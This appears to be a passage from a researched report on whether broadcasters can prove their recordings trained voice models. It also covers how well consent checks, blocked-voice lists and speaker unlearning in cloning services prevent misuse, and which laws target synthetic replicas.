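*AudioTrace* tests models that answer questions about audio. The researchers fine-tuned three such models on 640 YouTube recordings and held back 645 similar ones. Each model wrote 30 questions about a recording and answered them, and the researchers measured its confidence in the answers. They assumed that the owner of a recording wouldn't know which questions and transcripts the developer had used in training. With that information, the AUC rose from less than 0.6 to about 0.82, which suggests that a developer could test its own model much more effectively than an outsider could.

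Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, studied two models whose developers had published their full training data. Membership tests had high AUCs on GigaSpeech, 0.88 and 0.91, but a simple classifier that never used the models reached 0.79 just by measuring differences in sound between GigaSpeech's training and test recordings. On two collections without such differences, the membership tests did no better than guessing.

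The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for a positive result, which is the share of training material that a test found divided by its false-alarm rate. Both ratios for Cai and colleagues come from one model, CosyVoice2.

| Test | What the tester needs | AUC | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, speaker | A few recordings, and a service that accepts reference clips | 0.84 to almost 1 | About 85 |
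| Cai and colleagues, single recording | The recording, its transcript and a copy of the original model | 0.80 to 0.90 | About 28 |
| *AudioTrace*, single recording | The recording and the model's token probabilities | 0.55 to 0.60 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Dong and colleagues, matched collections | The recording and the model's token probabilities | 0.49 to 0.52 | Not reported |

A likelihood ratio of 85 would be strong evidence if it applied outside the laboratory, but Cai and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, in which a model is trained many times on a small set of recordings. Pretraining uses far more speech, so one presenter's influence is probably much harder to detect. A company can also weaken the evidence by using a training method that limits the influence of each example. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a model this way, both of their tests fell almost to chance, though such methods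 usually make the speech worse.

### Whether a broadcaster could use this evidence today

Laboratory researchers can count a test's false alarms because they know which recordings they left out of training, but a broadcaster testing a commercial model doesn't know this. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the broadcaster therefore cannot show how often the test would give a positive result for a developer who hadn't used the recording. Measuring that properly would require training the same model again without the recording.

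Comparing old programmes with ones broadcast after a model's training ended may not show whether the model was trained on the old ones. Newer programmes mention different events and may use different microphones, and the test could pick up those differences instead. Dong and colleagues found this problem in standard speech datasets. Zhang and colleagues also object to using unpublished recordings from the same period as the comparison. Publishing a programme leads other people to quote and discuss it, so a model might have learned its content from those other sources. This also weakens tests on a presenter's whole catalogue, even when the result is statistically significant.

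Zhang and colleagues consider three kinds of evidence sounder: a watermark added before publication, a long passage of the recording that the model reproduces, and a randomly chosen "canary". A podcaster could make a canary by choosing one of 1,000 code numbers at random and reading it out in an episode, then later measuring how readily the model predicts each of the 1,000 numbers. If the model never encountered the chosen number, the probability that the number ranks among the top *k* of *N* possibilities is at most *k*/*N*, so the probability that it ranks first is at most 1 in 1,000. The podcaster would need to prove that the choice was random, and a model that had encountered the number only once might not memorize it.

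Membership inference is therefore not good enough today to prove that a company pretrained a model on a broadcaster's programmes. It could still help plaintiffs such as those in *Marin v. Google* justify a demand for documents. The speaker test would be most useful against a company suspected of fine-tuning a voice on one presenter, but the presenter can't run it on a product that offers only fixed voices, because the test requires a service that accepts reference clips.

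Tests that need token probabilities usually require the developer's cooperation or a court order, and a court could order the developer to hand over its training records instead. The AI Act's summaries of training content may help a broadcaster decide whom to ask.

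## Consent checks in voice-cloning services, and the misuse of broadcasters' voices

A presenter who can't prove that a company trained on their old programmes may care more about preventing a clone of their voice. Voice-cloning companies can help, because customers have to give them a recording of the voice, and they can refuse to clone it until the speaker agrees. Their consent checks range from a ticked box to a live reading. These checks prevent less misuse if people can easily evade them, or if fraudsters can clone a voice without such a service.

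### The checks in use

The simplest check is a box that customers tick to declare that they have the right to clone the voice. Dishonest customers can tick it anyway, and honest ones can misunderstand it. For example, a radio station that owns the copyright in its archive might tick the box in good faith, although the presenter never agreed to a clone.

Google asks for a recorded statement before it clones a voice with Chirp 3, its speech synthesis service. The speaker says "I am the owner of this voice" and consents to Google making a synthetic voice model from it, according to the English text in Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*. Customers can't substitute their own wording, according to Google Cloud's *Chirp 3:即時 Custom Voice*, the Chinese version of the instructions.

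Microsoft's statement has speakers name themselves and the company that will use their voice. This leaves a better record than Google's wording, but speakers say only that they are "aware" of the use, not that they agree to it. Neither statement limits what the voice may say or how long it may be used. A presenter who reads one so that a station can automate its weather reports needs a separate contract to rule out political adverts. OpenAI also requires a consent recording and offers custom voices only to eligible customers, according to NodePit's *Create Voice Consent*.

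Google needs the consent recording only once, when it turns the reference clip into a voice cloning key. The customer stores the key and can use it on several devices at the same time. A presenter who later withdraws consent therefore depends on the customer to delete the key, or on Google to stop accepting it.

ElevenLabs, a large voice-cloning company, describes its live check in *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026). The customer reads a newly generated script aloud, and software compares that voice with the one in the uploaded sample. Because the script is new each time, nobody can find a recording of it in a presenter's archive and play it back. But a live reading also excludes people who have lost their voice to illness and want to recreate it from old recordings, so a service needs another procedure for them.

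The consent check is weakest against a reading produced by another cloning tool. The VoiceBox clones made by Kim and colleagues resembled their originals as closely as two real recordings of one person resemble each other, so software that measures only similarity would accept a good clone as readily as the real speaker. The service also needs to detect synthetic speech, and detectors make mistakes.

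### Why a list of blocked voices can't include everyone

ElevenLabs also compares uploaded samples with a list of "No Go Voices", which includes politicians, celebrities and other widely recognised people. This protects some people who have never heard of the company. The list might include a famous television presenter but probably not the host of a local radio programme.

Adding every broadcaster would cause many false matches, because the software has to compare each upload with every voice on the list. If *p* is the chance that one comparison wrongly finds a match and the list has *N* voices, the chance that an innocent customer matches somebody is about

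1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The formula treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true. With an error rate of one in 10,000, checking against a list of 1,000 voices would wrongly stop about 10% of customers, and checking against 10,000 would stop about 63%. Keeping that figure at 1% with 10,000 voices would require an error rate of one in a million. The company would also have to store a speaker embedding or something similar for everyone on the list, which is the kind of data the Illinois plaintiffs object to.

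### Consumer Reports' test of six services

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six companies' voice-cloning products and announced the results in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* The fullest account of the method is in *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by the organisation's director of technology policy.

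The researchers chose services that were free or cheap and had different safeguards. They then tried to clone the voice of an employee of the organisation from publicly available audio, as a stranger might.

| Service | Evidence of consent | Details needed to open an account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar declaration | More than a name and email address | Clone made easily |
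| Speechify | Ticked box or similar declaration | Name, email address or both | Clone made easily |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar declaration | Name, email address or both | Clone made easily |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar declaration | Name, email address or both | Clone made easily |
| Resemble AI | Phrase recorded live | More than a name and email address | Researchers got past the check |
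| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Name, email address or both | Check was somewhat effective |

NBC Miami reports that the researchers got past Resemble AI's live recording check by playing audio from a computer. It describes Descript's statement as hard to fake without a clone from another service. Lovo was still relying on customers' word about consent while defending a lawsuit by Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage over voices it had cloned itself.

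The test shows that a stranger could clone someone's voice with these products, but it didn't measure how often this happens. The researchers picked the six products to represent a range of practices, so the results don't show what share of the market has weak checks.

Brookman recommends that companies ask for a recording of a unique script and collect credit card details so that they can trace a fraudulent clip to a customer. He also suggests blocking phrases common in scams. That could catch a fake plea for bail money, but a fake investment tip from a financial journalist may use the same words as a real one.

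ElevenLabs has since described stronger protection than Consumer Reports found. Besides the live reading and the blocked list, it can trace audio to the account that produced it, and it has begun adding Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark. But the company does not specify which of its cloning products require the live reading, so the weakness may remain in some. A new outside test of the same six services would be more informative than any company's description of its own safeguards.

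### Fakes of Joe Rogan, Martin Lewis and Monika Tódová

Joe Rogan hosts one of the world's most popular podcasts, and thousands of hours of his speech are online. In early 2023 a fake clip on TikTok appeared to show him recommending a supplement for men. A year later the news site 404 Media found clones of Rogan and other celebrities in YouTube adverts for scams involving Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes. Brookman cites these adverts but does not identify the cloning tool or the recordings behind them. YouTube removed more than 1,000 videos, which had almost 200 million views in total. Nobody has published how much money viewers lost in total.

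The harm is clearer in the case of Martin Lewis, a British financial journalist and television and radio presenter. In July 2023 a fake video on Facebook showed him recommending an investment supposedly backed by Elon Musk. Lewis has never appeared in adverts, which is partly why people trust his advice. A man from Brighton later told the BBC that he had lost £76,000 after seeing a fake of Lewis and Musk. The makers of these videos are unknown, as are the software and recordings they used.

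Days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Both said the conversation was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that it was made with AI. Tódová is not a broadcaster by profession, but the fake depended on listeners believing that a politician would talk to a well-known reporter. Šimečka's party finished second. The recording may have lost it votes, but nobody has been able to measure the effect, and the tool and source audio remain unidentified.

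In January 2024, a fake recording of President Joe Biden discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, identified ElevenLabs as the source of the voice. Reporters found the magician who had made the recording for a political consultant. The magician said it had taken less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Because ElevenLabs has customer accounts, there were records of who had made the voice, which there would not be if a fraudster had run a model at home.

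None of these cases produced evidence that the cloning model had trained on the victim's own speech, and it would not have needed to.

### One clip out of 1.8 million

A cloning service may need only one usable ten-second clip to copy a voice. A presenter's 5,000 hours of archived programmes would make 1.8 million clips of that length, though many will include music, guests or several people talking at once. If 39% were usable, the share that Emilia's software kept in its makers' test, about 700,000 would remain.

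Removing recordings one at a time is therefore almost useless. If the presenter got 99.9% of the usable clips taken offline, 700 would be left. A presenter who is on air for five hours a week also produces up to 1,800 new clips in that time. To keep a cloning tool from getting a sample, a refusal has to cover every copy, including those that listeners recorded at home.

Keeping the clips out of training data doesn't close this gap, as the similarity scores for VoiceBox and F5-TTS showed. Human listeners agreed when Kim and colleagues asked them to rate how much a recording resembled the voice in a reference clip. For speakers outside the training data, VoiceBox's clones averaged 4.47, while other genuine recordings of the same speakers averaged only 3.70. The clones probably scored higher because a model copies the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood along with the voice. Google Cloud,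 for example, warns that a muffled recording will produce muffled speech. A broadcaster's clean studio sound therefore helps anyone who wants to make a convincing clone.

Some clips work much worse than others. In another test by Lee and colleagues, F5-TTS had an average similarity score of only 0.217 when imitating actors performing short sentences with strong emotion, compared with 0.668 when imitating people reading audiobooks. The scoring software may be less reliable on short, emotional speech, but the result still suggests that one clip may not always be enough. If one fails, a fraudster with hundreds of thousands to choose from can try another.

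### When refusing or adding obstacles might still work

A refusal by a whole group of speakers could have more effect than one presenter's. The experiments with VoiceBox and F5-TTS used English speech, so they don't show what happens when a model is trained on almost no speech in a particular accent or language. In 2018 Jia and colleagues reported that their cloning system could not transfer accents. A modern model trained on very little Māori would probably speak it badly, and a clone of a Māori presenter might then sound wrong to anyone who knows the language.

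But that protection would be fragile. A fraudster could fine-tune an open-weight model on a few hours of broadcasts, or clone the presenter in English instead. Speakers of the language might also lack good speech synthesis.

The case for obstacles in commercial services is stronger. Brookman told senators that scammers mostly use AI products that are already on sale or free, rather than building their own. He also cites a school athletic director in Maryland who reportedly used cloning tools to fake racist remarks by the principal. Someone acting on a grudge may give up if the tool asks for a live reading or a credit card, but an organised group that expects to steal thousands of pounds from each victim has more reason to look for a way round these checks.

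A consent check may be useful even if people can evade it, because evasion takes effort and can leave evidence of intent, since playing a recording into the check is a deliberate act. Neither the companies nor Consumer Reports has published figures on whether these checks prevent enough casual misuse to justify the inconvenience to honest customers.

### Making a model unable to imitate a chosen speaker

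Researchers have tried to block particular voices in the model itself, which they call speaker unlearning. Kim and colleagues took advantage of the fact that VoiceBox can speak without a reference clip, in which case it produces a random voice. Their training repeats these steps:

1. The original model reads a text in a random voice.
2. The new model receives the same text with a clip of someone who has objected.
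3. The software adjusts the new model to produce the random voice instead of the objector's.
4. Ordinary training on other speakers continues alongside, so that the model does not lose its general ability to clone.

The random voice matters because a user could undo a predictable change. If the model only raised the pitch, for instance, the user could lower it again. The method also worked for someone who was not in the original training data, as most objectors would need it to.

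Lee and colleagues avoid retraining. While F5-TTS is generating speech, their software compares its internal numbers for the objector's clip with the average for 30 other people. The difference gives a direction, *s*, associated with the objector's voice. If *x* is a set of the model's internal numbers, the software replaces it with

*x*′ = *x* − 1.2 (*x* · *s*) *s*

A factor of 1 would remove exactly the part of *x* that points in the objector's direction, and a factor of 1.2 removes slightly more. The software applies this removal only in the parts of the model and at the stages of generation where the objector differs most from the average.

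The table compares the results. A successful method lowers the first score and leaves the second unchanged.

| Method and model | Similarity for blocked speakers | Similarity for other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, VoiceBox, ten speakers from the training data | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| Kim and colleagues, VoiceBox, one speaker from outside it | 0.678 → 0.186 | 0.649 → 0.630 |
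| The same method on F5-TTS, as rerun by Lee and colleagues | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |
| Lee and colleagues' own method, F5-TTS, speakers from the training data | 0.657 → 0.477 | Unchanged |
| Lee and colleagues' own method, F5-TTS, speakers from outside it | 0.668 → 0.488 | Unchanged |

In the original experiment, clones of other people's voices got only slightly worse. They scored 3% lower, and the rate of wrong words rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. The rerun on F5-TTS took 430 hours on two graphics cards, blocked the chosen speakers poorly and made everyone else's clones noticeably less accurate. Lee and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but they used the original team's code, so the good results with VoiceBox may not carry over to other models.

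Their own method needs no training, but the resulting voice is still fairly recognisable, much closer to the original than an unrelated person's would be. The blocked speech also contained more wrong words for people outside the training data (3.3% compared with 2.0%), but this matters little if the aim is to stop the clone.

The "unchanged" scores depend on software recognising whose clip it has received. If it mistook an ordinary customer for an objector, it would distort the customer's voice. The same problem limits lists of blocked voices, and it would grow as more people objected. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could restrict others who sound similar. They tested up to ten objectors at once, whereas a country has thousands of broadcasters.

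### What changes when anyone can run the model

A company that hosts a cloning model can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the customer's account. No company has that control over an open-weight model. Its users can remove any part they don't like, including a consent check, a blocked list or a filter like the one Lee's team designed, which works alongside the model and can be switched off.

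Changes to the parameters are harder to remove. A developer could apply Kim's method before release and publish only the altered model. But a user with enough recordings of a blocked presenter could probably fine-tune the model to imitate that presenter again, and the altered model would still imitate everyone who had not objected in time. Releasing an altered model also doesn't change the copies of F5-TTS or Qwen3-TTS that people have already downloaded.

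Checks on commercial services still have some use, because running a model at home takes a suitable computer and some technical knowledge, although ready-made applications reduce the need for both. Brookman testified in May 2025, before the release of Qwen3-TTS and Voxtral, that scammers rely mostly on existing products. Free models also count as existing products. Stricter services would probably push the more determined fraudsters towards open-weight models, where a victim has less chance of finding out who made the clone.

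### Laws aimed at the replica itself

Because anyone with a short clip may be able to clone a voice, some legislators have focused on the synthetic voice rather than the recording used to make it. Under a law against unauthorised digital replicas, the victim has to show that the synthetic voice is recognisably theirs and that they didn't permit it. They don't have to prove that a company trained on a particular programme, or know which clip a fraudster used.

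Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect on 1 July 2024. It protects everyone's voice, not just singers', and covers both real and simulated voices if people can readily identify the speaker. Anyone who publishes a clone knowing that the speaker didn't authorise it is liable. The Act also makes companies liable for tools whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. Most cloning services could argue that their primary purpose is narration or dubbing.

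Denmark's government proposed a similar right in 2025, as an amendment to copyright law. It would let people object when others share realistic imitations of their voice or appearance without consent, with exceptions for satire and parody. The proposal concerns sharing, so it would not by itself stop anyone from making a clone in private. The government planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026, but it is unclear whether parliament has passed it.

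The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right in the United States. McDermott (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. On 30 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked it in the full Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). One senator can block a bill this way only when its supporters try to pass it without a recorded vote, so the Senate could still pass the act with one. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

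The table uses the 2025 text of NO FAKES for liability and duration, which the 2026 version may have changed.

| | Tennessee | Denmark | NO FAKES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Publishing or commercially using a real or simulated voice | Sharing a realistic imitation | Publishing or distributing a digital replica |
| Liability for toolmakers | If unauthorised voices or likenesses are the tool's primary purpose | None specific to cloning tools | If the tool is primarily for unauthorised replicas of particular people |
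| Protection after death | Ten years, longer if the heirs keep using the right | 50 years | Up to 70 years, if the heirs keep renewing the right |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Proposed; adoption unclear | Approved in committee, then blocked in the full Senate |

Protection after death would matter to archives because UK data protection law gives no rights over the voices of dead presenters. In most circumstances, neither Tennessee's rule nor the 2025 text of NO FAKES would cover a general cloning model such as F5-TTS, because its developers did not build it to imitate particular people.

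These laws would do little against the person who made the fake adverts with Martin Lewis, because fraud is already a crime and Lewis can't sue someone he can't find. Platforms are easier to find, but Brookman points out that section 230, a provision of American law, often protects them from liability for what their users post. That protection doesn't cover federal intellectual property claims, and NO FAKES would create such a claim. The 2025 text also required platforms to remove a replica after a valid notice.

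Civil liberties groups object to that part. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of dealing with the real privacy harms of replicas. The concern is reasonable, because a platform that risks damages by leaving a clip online has little reason to defend a parody of a politician or a presenter. A narrower duty covering only paid adverts would raise fewer of these problems. Platforms take money for adverts and can check them before they run, and both the Rogan and Lewis fakes reached people through paid adverts.
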